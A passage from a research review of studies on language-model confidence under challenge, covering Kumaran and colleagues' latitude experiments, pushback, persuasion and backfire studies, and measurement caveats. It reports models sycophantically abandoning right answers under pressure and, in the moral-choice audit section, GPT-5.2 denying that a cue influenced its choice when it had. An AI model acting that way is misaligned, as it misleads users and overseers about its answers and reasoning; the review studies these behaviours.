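- **First answer.** The prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".
- **Advice.** The adviser agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or had its own answer replaced with "xx".
- **Accuracy.** The adviser was supposedly right 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100% of the time.

That makes 36 conditions, and Gemma answered the same 2,000 questions in each. The researchers measured confidence from the token probabilities of "a" and "b". They first divided the model's raw output scores by 3.3, because this brought confidence closest to accuracy on 40,000 other questions.

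The condition with both answers replaced by "xx" is the baseline, since it gives the model no new information. Psychologists can't run this condition on people because, even if they withhold the advice, participants remember the answer they just gave. Simply asking a language model the question again doesn't create this condition either, because its first answer stays in the conversation.

In the baseline, Gemma's average confidence in its first answer rose by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the two-turn procedure alone didn't shift the model's confidence.

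### Two effects in opposite directions

When the prompt showed the first answer but gave no advice, confidence in that answer rose by 0.21. The model never changed its answer in this condition, so its accuracy stayed the same and nothing justified the extra confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues call this a **choice-supportive bias**: in the latitude experiments, the model is more confident in an answer when it can see that it already gave that answer. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes the human form of the bias as attributing more good qualities to an option because one chose it.

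Opposing advice had the reverse effect. Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases when the prompt hid the first answer, and in 39.2% when the prompt showed it. Average confidence in the first answer changed roughly like this:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Opposing | −0.58 | −0.20 |

The bottom row is a reconstruction. Kumaran and colleagues report effects of −0.58 and −0.41 for opposing advice, after removing the 0.21 due to showing the answer. In the text, they assign the −0.58 to the shown condition, but their comparison with an ideal observer, described below, is consistent only if the two labels are swapped. The effect in the shown condition is then −0.41 + 0.21 = −0.20.

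When the answer was visible, confidence rose by 0.21 without advice and fell by about 0.20 with opposing advice. Contradiction therefore lowered confidence by about 0.41 relative to no advice, which is the opposite of entrenchment.

A study without the no-advice condition could mistake the effect of the visible answer for entrenchment. If the visible answer raises confidence from 0.75 to 0.96 and a mild objection then lowers it to 0.86, the study would record a rise of 0.11 even though the objection reduced confidence.

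Gemma's average confidence still fell after opposing advice because the advice came from a source with a stated accuracy, which was often high. A user who only writes "I don't think that's right" gives the model less evidence that its answer is wrong, so the confidence boost from the visible answer could more easily outweigh the objection.

### Comparison with an ideal observer

To judge the size of these changes, Kumaran and colleagues calculated what an **ideal Bayesian observer** would do. The observer starts from the model's initial confidence and takes the adviser's stated accuracy, *r*, at face value. With two options, an opposing adviser is right with probability *r* if the first answer is wrong, and mistaken with probability 1 − *r* if the first answer is right. Bayes' rule then gives:

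$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

For agreeing advice, the fraction is the other way up.

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The ideal observer would keep its answer but lower the odds to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a confidence of 0.63.

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the ideal. In this example, confidence starts at 0.80 and should ideally fall by 0.17. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 0.37, so the model would switch answers. Agreeing advice moved confidence only 1.10 times as far as the ideal, which would take it from 0.80 to 0.91 instead of the ideal 0.90.

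Kumaran and colleagues also report how far the model's final confidence in its first answer was above or below the ideal, on average:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Agreeing | +0.051 | +0.090 |
| Opposing | −0.300 | +0.086 |

A positive score means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The largest errors are underconfidence when the answer is hidden and the advice opposes it, and overconfidence when the answer is shown and there is no advice.

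When the answer was in view, opposing advice lowered the model's confidence, but not by enough. The +0.086 in the bottom right means the model was still more confident than it should have been, which could be mistaken for entrenchment. In this cell, the boost from the visible answer more than cancelled the overreaction to the advice, so even a score near zero would not have shown that the model was weighing the evidence well.

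The ideal is the same in both columns because the questions and the advice were the same, so the difference between the columns is the effect of showing the answer. That effect is 0.21 without advice, 0.04 with agreeing advice and 0.39 with opposing advice. A ceiling effect probably explains the 0.04, since agreeing advice had already pushed confidence close to 1.

The 0.39 makes another ratio in the paper harder to interpret. For opposing advice with the answer shown, Kumaran and colleagues subtract the boost they measured without advice and find that confidence still moved 2.0 times as far as the ideal. This assumes that the boost is 0.21 with or without opposing advice. Either the boost is larger under opposing advice, or the advice has less influence when the answer is shown, and we can't tell which from these data.

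### How much weight the ratio can bear

The ratio of 2.58 is less constant than the worked example suggests. If the adviser is said to be right 100% of the time, the ideal observer's confidence in the first answer falls to zero. The model's confidence can't fall further, so the ratio can't exceed 1. At 60% accuracy, the ideal fall from 0.80 is 0.07, so a fall to zero would give a ratio of 11. At 50%, the ideal change is zero and the ratio is undefined. The overall figure therefore depends on which accuracies the researchers chose, and the weaker sources probably contribute most to it.

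The confidence levels below which Gemma switched answers show the overreaction more directly. An ideal observer would switch only if its confidence was lower than the adviser's accuracy. For advisers with 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy, Gemma usually switched when its confidence was below 77%, 92% and 96%, respectively, if its first answer was hidden. It could therefore drop an answer in which it had 75% confidence because an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed.

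Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, found a similar response to worthless advice in two small newer models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B. On four-option questions, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, yet its advice still made both models more likely to choose the option it suggested, as did advice from sources described as worse than chance. Both models also adjusted too little for the stated accuracy. Raising it from 5% to 95% should have increased the effect of the advice by 5.89 in log-odds, but the increase was 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Such a model would overreact to weak sources without necessarily overreacting to strong ones.

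Kumaran and colleagues treat the gap between 2.58 and 1.10 as evidence of a special sensitivity to criticism. They argue that it counts against **sycophancy**, the tendency to go along with whatever a user or adviser says, as the whole explanation, because a sycophantic model should overweight agreement as well. It also counts against a confirmation bias, in which a model would give extra weight to advice it already agrees with. (Because of the ceiling effect, they can rule this out only when the answer is hidden.)

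But a model could show the same gap even if it gave agreement and disagreement equal weight. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested twelve models and found that they gave their own initial probabilities too little weight once outside evidence arrived. This weight should be 1 on the log-odds scale, but on arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65.

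Suppose a model gives its initial view about two-thirds of its proper weight and any advice 1.7 times its proper weight. Starting from 0.80, with a 70%-accurate adviser, it would end at 0.37 after disagreement and 0.91 after agreement, the same numbers as in the worked example. Agreeing advice looks well weighted only because underweighting the initial view nearly cancels overweighting the advice. The latitude experiments don't show whether Gemma works this way, but the two ratios could arise without a special response to criticism.

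### Why a visible answer raises confidence

Gemma is reluctant to change an answer it can see, but on easy questions, at least, it still processes the question instead of just copying the answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by asking it to pick the even number out of two, which it always got right at first. In some trials, they replaced its answer with the wrong one before the second turn. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own right answer only 8.8% of the time, a difference that copying alone can't explain. This doesn't rule out some copying on hard questions, where the model's own knowledge gives it less reason to overrule the answer in the prompt.

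The bias might also arise because models give more weight to anything written in the prompt than to what they have to recall from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and put 400 of their latitudes in the prompt, so that it contained all the relevant information. The bias persisted. Gemma changed 33.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 17.2% when they were shown. The paper's main text reports no significant difference in the bias from the original experiment, but a figure caption describes it as significantly smaller.

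The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. Gemma then changed 31.3% of answers when they were hidden and 33.2% when they were shown. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model sticks only to its own answers. However, the new prompt also included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer, so the warning may have weakened the effect.

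Later studies disagree about whether ownership matters:

- **Different message, higher confidence.** Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, placed the same answer in either the model's message or the user's. Six open-weight models gave it 16 to 27 points more confidence, on average, when it was in the model's message. The models hadn't necessarily chosen these answers, since the researchers inserted all four options in turn.
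- **Different label, similar rating.** Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, kept the text fixed and changed only a line naming its author. Across 40 model versions, answers labelled as the model's own scored just 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale.
- **Different author, same protection.** Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B its earlier reasoning and answer, either as its own message or as another participant's solution, and then added a wrong suggestion. Having a correct earlier answer in view reduced the damage from the suggestion by 22.3 percentage points when the prompt presented it as the model's own, and by 22.2 points when it credited someone else.

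Ni's result conflicts most directly with the ownership explanation. But Ni showed full reasoning, which can persuade a model regardless of who wrote it, while Kumaran and colleagues showed only the letter of an answer. Ni also measured changes in answers, not confidence. The results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that an answer's position in the chat format matters, but Ni also moved the text between positions and found no detectable difference.

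An answer already in the conversation fairly clearly has a strong influence, but it is unclear whether the answer has to be the model's own. Either way, an answer that raises confidence can hide the effect of a challenge, so the distinction matters less for measuring entrenchment.

Keeping a model's earlier response in view also makes the model less likely to correct its mistakes. A brief note giving the right answer led Qwen3.5-27B to correct 80.2% of its wrong answers when its earlier response was absent, but only 23.3% when its reasoning and answer were in view. Some of that gap exists without any note, since the model also corrects itself less often when its answer is in view. After subtracting the no-note rates, Ni still finds that the note corrected 40 percentage points fewer errors with the earlier response in view. Adding an explanation to the note raised the correction rate in that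 condition from 23.3% to 71.4%, so the model could still respond to an argument.

### Do other models behave the same way?

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the latitude experiment on other models, using harder versions of the questions for GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI:

| Model | Changed answer when opposed, hidden | Changed answer when opposed, shown | Confidence boost from showing answer | Opposing advice, relative to ideal | Agreeing advice, relative to ideal |
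| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | +0.21 | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | +0.20 | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | +0.14 | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – | – |

OpenAI doesn't provide the output scores for o1-preview, so the researchers could count how often it changed its answer but not measure its confidence. They also tried DeepSeek 7B on a different task. DeepSeek changed its answer more often after advice that agreed with it (47.2%) than after advice that opposed it (33.7%). They didn't test it further, because the experiment can't show how a model weighs advice it can't follow.

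Seeing its own answer did little to stop GPT-4o from changing it when contradicted. The model still did so in 83.8% of cases, and its final confidence in the original answer was 0.25 below the ideal. Showing a model its answer can thus raise its confidence even if it usually gives in when contradicted.

GPT-4o's baseline also moved more than Gemma 3 12B's. With no advice and its first answer hidden, GPT-4o's confidence in that answer fell by 0.154, and Gemma 3 27B's fell by 0.079. The ratios for hidden answers don't subtract this drift, so they make both models look more sensitive to opposing advice than they are, and less sensitive to agreeing advice. Gemma 3 12B's ratios are the least distorted because its baseline hardly moved.

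None of the studies discussed here repeats the full experiment on the latest models, but some newer results point the same way. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had three scripted peers unanimously assert a wrong answer to questions that Qwen3.5-4B had first answered correctly. The model switched to the peers' answer on 8% of the questions when its earlier answer was visible and on 89% when it was hidden. Llama 3.1 8B, an older model, switched 90% of the time even when its earlier answer was visible.

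Sensitivity to contradiction also varies among large models. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) added a note saying that a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. Seven of the eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20, changed between 45% and 88% of their right answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gave no more wrong answers than it did without the note. These newer experiments count changed answers, so they can't show whether confidence moved too far in the answers that stayed the same.

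### How far the results generalise

Most of the confidence results come from two-option questions about latitude, but Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 12B on four-option general knowledge questions and multiple-choice maths problems. They fitted a statistical model to its general knowledge answers, using its initial confidence, the advice, and whether its first answer was visible. The fitted model closely predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of answer on the maths problems. This design has not been tested on free-form answers or on conversations in which a person objects in their own words.

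Inventing the adviser let the researchers set its accuracy, but it also made the ideal harder to determine. The calculation assumes that the model treats the stated accuracy as correct and that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. But the prompt said the adviser was trained on exactly the same dataset, and two models with the same training may well make the same mistakes. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence than the formula assumes, so even a ratio of 1.10 for agreeing advice might be too high.

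The analysis is also limited by its use of token probabilities as the only measure of confidence. In a follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will later keep its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. Token probabilities did not consistently show this gap. The 0.21 boost from a visible answer might therefore be larger or smaller in stated confidence, which is the only kind most users see.

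## Do challenges make models hold on, give in or harden?

The latitude experiments stated how accurate the adviser was. A user who objects to a chatbot's answer usually gives no measure of their accuracy, and often no reason for the objection. In most experiments on such challenges, models either keep their answer or give it up. A few experiments report models moving away from the position a message argued for, but none of those discussed here measured the model's confidence in an answer it had already given and compared it with its confidence after simply being asked the question again.

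### Objections without a reason

In 2023, several research groups challenged models with little more than "Are you sure?". In the best known of these studies, the FlipFlop experiment, Philippe Laban and colleagues found that the question alone made models change their answers and become less accurate, according to Tran. Studies of this kind mostly counted the right answers that models abandoned, and rarely the wrong ones they corrected.

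*Room to Reconsider* (November 2026) counts both and finds that the balance depends on how much a model can write before giving its final answer. Small models from the Qwen3 and OLMo-2 families answered multiple-choice questions, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write a short or a long reply before answering again.

| Model and test | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
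| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, general knowledge | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, school science | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

Longer replies greatly increased self-correction and barely changed how often the models gave up right answers. Whether pushback helps overall also depends on how many first answers were right. If *a* is that share, *c* the share of wrong answers corrected and *k* the share of right answers abandoned, then:

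$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

On general knowledge, 66% of Qwen3-4B's first answers were right. After pushback, with long replies, it corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, which added 14.7 percentage points to its accuracy (0.34 × 43.2), and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones, which took away 9.0 (0.66 × 13.6). The net gain was 5.7 points. If both rates stayed the same, pushback would lower accuracy on any test where the model starts above 76%.

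It isn't clear how much of this is a response to pushback at all. The experiment read the first answer directly from the model's token probabilities, before it had written any reasoning, so the challenge was also the model's first opportunity to think. A neutral request to work through the question might have corrected just as many errors, and the study has no such condition. (Tran found that neither empty challenges nor re-asks repaired wrong trivia answers, perhaps because reasoning helps little with a fact the model can't recall.)

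A model's tone is also a poor guide to whether it changes its answer. With long replies, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its responses by conceding to the user but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers.

*Geometric Parrots* includes the missing control and uses much newer models. It asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, about computer-generated images, then replayed each conversation either with an unsupported assertion from the user or without one. False assertions made models abandon between 6% and 73% of their right answers, after subtracting the rate at which they abandoned right answers without an assertion. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave in least, but it also corrected the fewest of its wrong answers when challenged. Grok 4.6 gave in nearly as rarely and corrected many more, so a model can keep its right answers and still correct wrong ones.

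These studies measure persistence and giving in, not entrenchment.

### Repeated persuasion

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tracked the confidence of six models, including GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The models answered yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then received up to four rounds of messages arguing for the wrong answer. After each round, the researchers asked the question again in a separate prompt, which they kept out of the conversation history so that it could not influence later rounds.

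Most of the models gave in often. Averaged over the three kinds of question, GPT-4o-mini avoided switching from a right answer to a wrong one in 71.7% of cases, and Llama 3.2 3B in only 3.5%. Larger models did not always hold out more often. Qwen2.5-7B held out in 49.3% of cases, and the version ten times larger in 32.5%.

In another version of the experiment, models gave a confidence rating from 0 to 5 with each answer. When a model eventually switched its answer, its confidence started at 4.2 on average and declined round by round until the switch. Confidence stayed high in cases without a switch.

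Huang and colleagues suggest that falling confidence could serve as an early warning. They may be right, but they sorted the answers by when the model switched before drawing these curves, and that sorting could produce the same pattern even if the messages had no effect. There is also no comparison curve for four rounds of neutral conversation.

These results are still some evidence against hardening. If arguments made models more confident, confidence should rise in the answers the models kept, and looking only at those answers would exaggerate the rise. But confidence in those answers started near the top of a six-step scale, so it had little room to rise.

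Asking models for their confidence made many of them easier to persuade. Huang and colleagues had expected the opposite, because psychologists have found that people who repeatedly express an attitude tend to hold it more firmly. Resistance fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. GPT-4o-mini resisted 18.7 percentage points less often on average, and Qwen2.5-72B resisted less in every condition, but Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B often became more resistant.

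Asking a model for its confidence during the conversation may therefore increase or decrease the persistence the experiment is meant to measure, depending on the model.

### Twelve health claims

An experiment can find backfire only if its scoring allows for it, as Qi and Lerman's does. Of the 12 health claims they wrote, four were clearly false (for example, that 5G networks break the bonds in human DNA), four overstated something real (that the keto diet makes counting calories largely obsolete), and four were reasonable but absolute (that walking 10,000 steps a day has zero benefit beyond 7,500).

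Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o each rated every claim ten times on the seven-point scale, and the most common rating became the baseline. Each model then wrote a counter-claim against its own position. The researchers showed it that counter-claim, its earlier rating and its earlier reasoning, and attributed the counter-claim to one of four sources with one of four kinds of evidence:

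| Level | Source | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Anonymous Reddit user | Pilot study with 24 people and no control group |
| 2 | Registered dietitian | Survey of 380 people |
| 3 | Professor at Johns Hopkins | Ten-year study of 12,400 people |
| 4 | World Health Organization (WHO) | Replicated randomized trial with 8,200 people |

The models rated the claim ten more times for each of the 16 combinations. Qi and Lerman call their score **Trust Elasticity**. With $s_0$ for the baseline rating, $s_1$ for the later one, and *a* and *e* for the levels of authority and evidence, it is:

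$$TE = \frac{d\,(s_1 - s_0)}{a \times e}$$

Here *d* is +1 if the model started at neutral or below and −1 if it started above, so movement towards the counter-claim is always positive. A model that goes from "Disagree" (2) to "Neutral" (4) after a counter-claim from a professor with a ten-year study scores 2/9, or 0.22. If it goes to "Strongly Disagree" (1) instead, it scores −0.11, which counts as backfire.

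| Model | Clearly false | Overstated | Absolute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.113 | 0.217 | 0.245 |
| Grok-3 | 0.169 | 0.407 | 0.448 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.264 | 0.323 | 0.728 |

Every average is positive. Qi and Lerman conclude that models are immune to persuasion on clearly false claims and open to it on the others, with no consistent backfire. In this report's terms, the models mostly persisted on the false claims and gave in on the rest, although some of these changes were improvements. Qwen, for example, had agreed with the keto claim and was moved by the counter-claim that counting calories still matters.

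The absence of backfire on the false claims is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that already answers "Strongly Disagree" can't disagree more strongly, so its score can't fall below zero. Qi and Lerman don't report the baseline ratings, but models very probably started at or near the end of the scale on claims like the one about 5G. None of the 16 averages for these claims is negative, but we would expect that from a floor effect whether or not the counter-claims hardened the models' positions.

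Using the most common of ten ratings also hides small changes. If a model answers "Disagree" nine times and "Strongly Disagree" once, and later answers six and four, its average has moved 0.3 points towards the end of the scale but its most common rating is the same. (Some of the printed scores imply fractions of a step, so parts of the analysis may have used averages instead.)

Dividing by the strength of the source and evidence also distorts the score. A one-step move counts as 1 after the Reddit user's pilot study but only 0.06 after the WHO's trial, so the score can be near zero even when strong sources persuade the model. "Immune" is therefore too strong a word: in 14 of the 16 pairings of a model with a clearly false claim, at least one combination of source and evidence moved the model towards the falsehood.

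On the other eight claims, five of the 32 averages are negative, two for Qwen and three for Llama. The largest is Llama's −0.16 on vitamin C, which a shift of two and a half steps after the Reddit message would produce even with no change after the other 15. The case that looks most like hardening is Llama on the 10,000-step claim, where no combination moved it towards the counter-claim and its average was −0.08. But the second prompt also showed the model its earlier rating and reasoning, which could produce a small hardening by itself, and no condition showed these without a counter-claim.

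The appendix describes much stronger backfire, including a score of −6.00 for Llama on whether to stretch before exercise. This score appears to be a sign error. A six-step move on a seven-point scale goes from one end to the other, so Llama must have completely reversed its position. Consistent with this, the main results list a *positive* average of 1.49 for that claim.

Qi and Lerman collected stated confidence at both stages, but used it to study miscalibration. They also found that Qwen's internal probabilities for its ratings became more concentrated after counter-claims on two topics, which they interpret as firmer commitment. On one topic, ice baths, the counter-claims had changed the model's position, so some of the added certainty was probably in the new one.

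### Documents that contradict the model

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of accompanying text. In one condition, they rewrote every sentence of a helpful passage to support a wrong answer. GPT-4o's average stated confidence fell from 0.925 to 0.875 on science questions and from 0.915 to 0.866 on trivia. GPT-4o was the only model whose confidence fell significantly when it was given conflicting text.

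On maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 when it received a misleading solution, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. The model most likely copied the misleading solution and was confident in the copy. The rise does not establish a backfire effect, because the model answered from scratch in each condition and the score measures confidence in whatever answer it gave.

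Whether conflicting text appears to lower or raise a model's confidence also depends on whether it is compared with no text or with irrelevant text. On science questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average confidence was 0.85 with no text, 0.83 with conflicting text and 0.71 with irrelevant text.

### Movement in the wrong direction

Psychologists expected backfire in people on political topics, and some simulations of political opinion report it in models. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), simulated users moved further to their own side after 27% of messages from the opposite side when DeepSeek generated their opinions, 31% with GPT-4.1-mini and 40% with GPT-4o-mini. We can't interpret these rates without knowing how often opinions move that way without a message. In the human retests, for example, belief in false claims rose in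 about a quarter of people who had received no correction.

In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) told models to answer as 526 real Americans, described by party, age, income and other traits, and asked what these people thought of the opposing party's supporters. The real people had become slightly less hostile, by 0.21 points on an 11-point scale, after taking part in a deliberation with balanced policy briefings. When GPT-5.1 answered as them, hostility rose by 0.50 points after it was given the briefings, but fell by 0.75 points after it was given articles about pasta, gardening or chess as a comparison.

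The political briefing therefore raised GPT-5.1's hostility by 1.25 points relative to irrelevant reading. This is a large effect with a sensible control, but only GPT-5.1 showed it. Gemini 2.0 Flash became less hostile after both kinds of text, especially the political one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B also moved in the same direction as humans, while DeepSeek V3 hardly changed.

The finding is real, but it is about role-play. The briefings were balanced and concerned policy, so they didn't contradict the hostile opinions, and GPT-5.1 was portraying partisans rather than defending its own answer. Wali and Tayyab think the model fell back on a stereotype of how partisans behave. It may have learned from human writing that political argument makes people angrier, which would exaggerate the backfire effect in people.

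The strongest evidence of backfire in a model's own choices comes from Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They asked five models which of two groups to save from death, for example five young people or six old ones, with and without a cue such as "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups. Roughly 700 tests found about 475 statistically significant effects of the cue, 84 of which went against it. Chance could account for only about 18 of those 84.

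Backfire was most common when the cue opposed a model's existing preference:

| Cue | Significant effects | Went against the cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposed the model's preference | 165 | 43 (26.1%) |
| Supported the model's preference | 183 | 24 (13.1%) |
| Model had no clear preference | 127 | 17 (13.4%) |

Regression to the mean can't explain this pattern, because it would make opposing cues look effective. Rerunning the baseline also moved choices by only about one percentage point.

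The effect varied greatly between models. GPT-5.2 went against the cue in 75% of its significant effects without reasoning and in 27% with reasoning. DeepSeek V3.2 almost never did. The effect also varied by task, and the overall rate on a set of everyday dilemmas was 0.2%.

These results resemble entrenchment more closely than any of the others, but the cue came before the model had given an answer, so there was no stated claim to challenge. The study measured how often a model chose each group across many comparisons, not its confidence in any one choice. The models' written reasoning also suggests a different cause, since it often mentioned fairness or discrimination when a cue backfired. A user who asks a model to favour the rich may lead it to compensate for a possible bias. GPT-5.2 usually denied that the cue had affected its choice, even when Blandfort and colleagues could show that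 it had.

In *BeliefScope*, Guo and Cui (2026) measured the probabilities models stated in 36 scenarios where someone, such as a manager or customer, pressed for a conclusion without adding any facts. They compared these with the probabilities stated when the same person expressed no preference. Llama 3.1 8B's stated probability moved an average of 8.6 points away from the conclusion the person wanted (95% interval 3.5 to 13.8).

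This is a controlled shift in a confidence score, but there are reasons to doubt that it reflects a hardened belief. The pressure had almost no effect when the model chose between "support", "uncertain" and "oppose". In a subset of the scenarios, the model was also the least consistent of three models when judging a statement and its opposite, so it may sometimes have given a score for the wrong statement. The person's preference was also fixed in advance, regardless of the model's original view, so a shift away from that preference was not necessarily a shift towards the original view.

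Instructions to resist pressure can cause the same kind of overshoot. When Guo and Cui told Gemma 3 12B to resist, its probabilities moved less in the direction of the pressure on average but more in total, because some now moved the opposite way. A developer who trains or prompts a model to resist pressure could accidentally cause backfire.

Even the direction of an effect can depend on the control. Qwen3-8B's choices moved slightly towards the pressure when the comparison message was inert, and slightly away from it when that message encouraged the model to weigh the evidence. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, found the same problem across 106 models, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Parikh compared a leading question ("Luna is the better choice, right?") with a neutral one about the same decision, such as a cat's name. When the neutral question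 was "Is Luna the better choice?", 35 models agreed significantly less with the leading version and 8 agreed significantly more. When both questions named the alternative, the split was 14 to 12. When both asked whether to "go with" Luna, it was 81 to 0.

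## Do different measures of confidence agree about the same conversation?

Whether a challenge seems to make a model more confident can depend on the measure of confidence as well as on the control. Tran's October 2026 study shows this by applying four measures to the same 200 trivia conversations with Qwen2.5-7B: stated confidence, the probability of the answer's tokens (its likelihood), the true/false judgment and the classifier on internal activations.

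For the classifier, Tran averaged the activations in the model's last layer over the answer's tokens and standardised them. This gives a list of numbers, $h_t$, for each turn *t*. The score is:

$$s_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v \cdot h_t}}$$

Tran chose the weights *v* to predict from first-turn activations whether an answer was right, and then kept them fixed. These are the average changes between the first answer and the second:

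| User's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | True/false judgment | Classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | 0.00 | +0.15 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Objects and gives the right answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 | +0.17 |

A researcher could report three different results from the bottom row alone, depending on the measure. Likelihood rose, which looks like entrenchment, stated confidence fell, which looks like growing doubt, and the true/false judgment didn't change.

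Much of this disagreement disappears once we subtract the changes after a re-ask. Objecting with a wrong answer then lowered all four measures, by 0.07, 0.12, 0.27 and 0.18. Objecting with the right answer changed them by −0.05, −0.05, −0.01 and +0.02. So the measures disagree about how confidence moved over the conversation, but they roughly agree that the objection either lowered it or made little difference. (These averages mix confidence in old and new answers.)

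In Prike and colleagues' human experiment on doubtful corrections, open-ended answers showed backfire but rating scales did not, even though it had a control group.

### Why repetition raises the likelihood

Likelihood rose by 0.14 whether the user asked again or agreed. The model had usually just written the same answer, and text that has already appeared is easier to predict. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) calls this self-reinforcement and finds that it is usually stronger for sentences that were initially more probable.

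Models probably learn from their training data to expect repetition. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found that, in a Wikipedia corpus of more than 5.7 billion tokens, words were more likely to appear in a passage if they had already appeared there. Speech models that listen and talk at once also repeat words from the conversation. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) inserted the word "purple" into conversations that had not contained it. The more often it was inserted, the more often the models said it over the next 20 seconds.

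An answer's likelihood also depends on the instruction before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five small models and four sets of questions, the average likelihood was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that originally produced the answer. A second message such as "Please answer again, briefly" is a new instruction, so it could raise the likelihood even if the model favours the answer no more than before.

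Likelihood can rise when a model switches to a wrong answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions and then tried to persuade it to change its answers. In 23.7% of the conversations where likelihood rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so the rise reflected confidence in the new answer.

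They also scored the second-turn answers as direct replies to the original question, leaving out the conversation in between. On trivia questions, the average gap between likelihood and accuracy was 8.1 percentage points without the conversation and 26.4 with it. Most of the excess confidence therefore came from the conversation.

### What the classifier follows

On the 81 answers that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both before and after being asked again, the classifier's score rose by 0.38. It rose by 0.64 on the 65 answers that became right when the user objected and supplied the right answer. The score fell when the model dropped a right answer for a wrong one. Tran concludes that the score follows whichever answer the model keeps or adopts, regardless of whether it is true.

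On 81 questions that the model kept answering wrong, the score rose by 0.38 when the user only asked again, so that rise was not a reaction to opposition. When the user objected and urged a different wrong answer, the score rose by 0.27, which means opposition lowered it by 0.11 relative to re-asking. On the same questions, the true/false judgment rose by 0.01 after the re-ask and fell by 0.17 after the objection.

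A floor effect probably contributed to these rises. Tran first scored the classifier on the questions used to train it, and it separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. The scores for wrong answers must have started near zero, so they had little room to fall.

To check this, Tran retrained the classifier several times, each time scoring it only on questions left out of training. The rise after a re-ask shrank only slightly on Qwen2.5-7B, to 0.32, and was 0.20 on Llama 3 8B. The other four models showed no clear rise after a re-ask. The rise on Qwen2-7B was 0.07, with an interval that included zero, and Mistral 7B and Phi-4 showed falls. On Qwen2.5-14B, the score fell by 0.10 after a re-ask and rose by 0.12 after agreement. The original analysis had found rises in all 24 combinations of model and question set, so some of that consistency probably came from scoring the classifier on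 questions it had been trained on.

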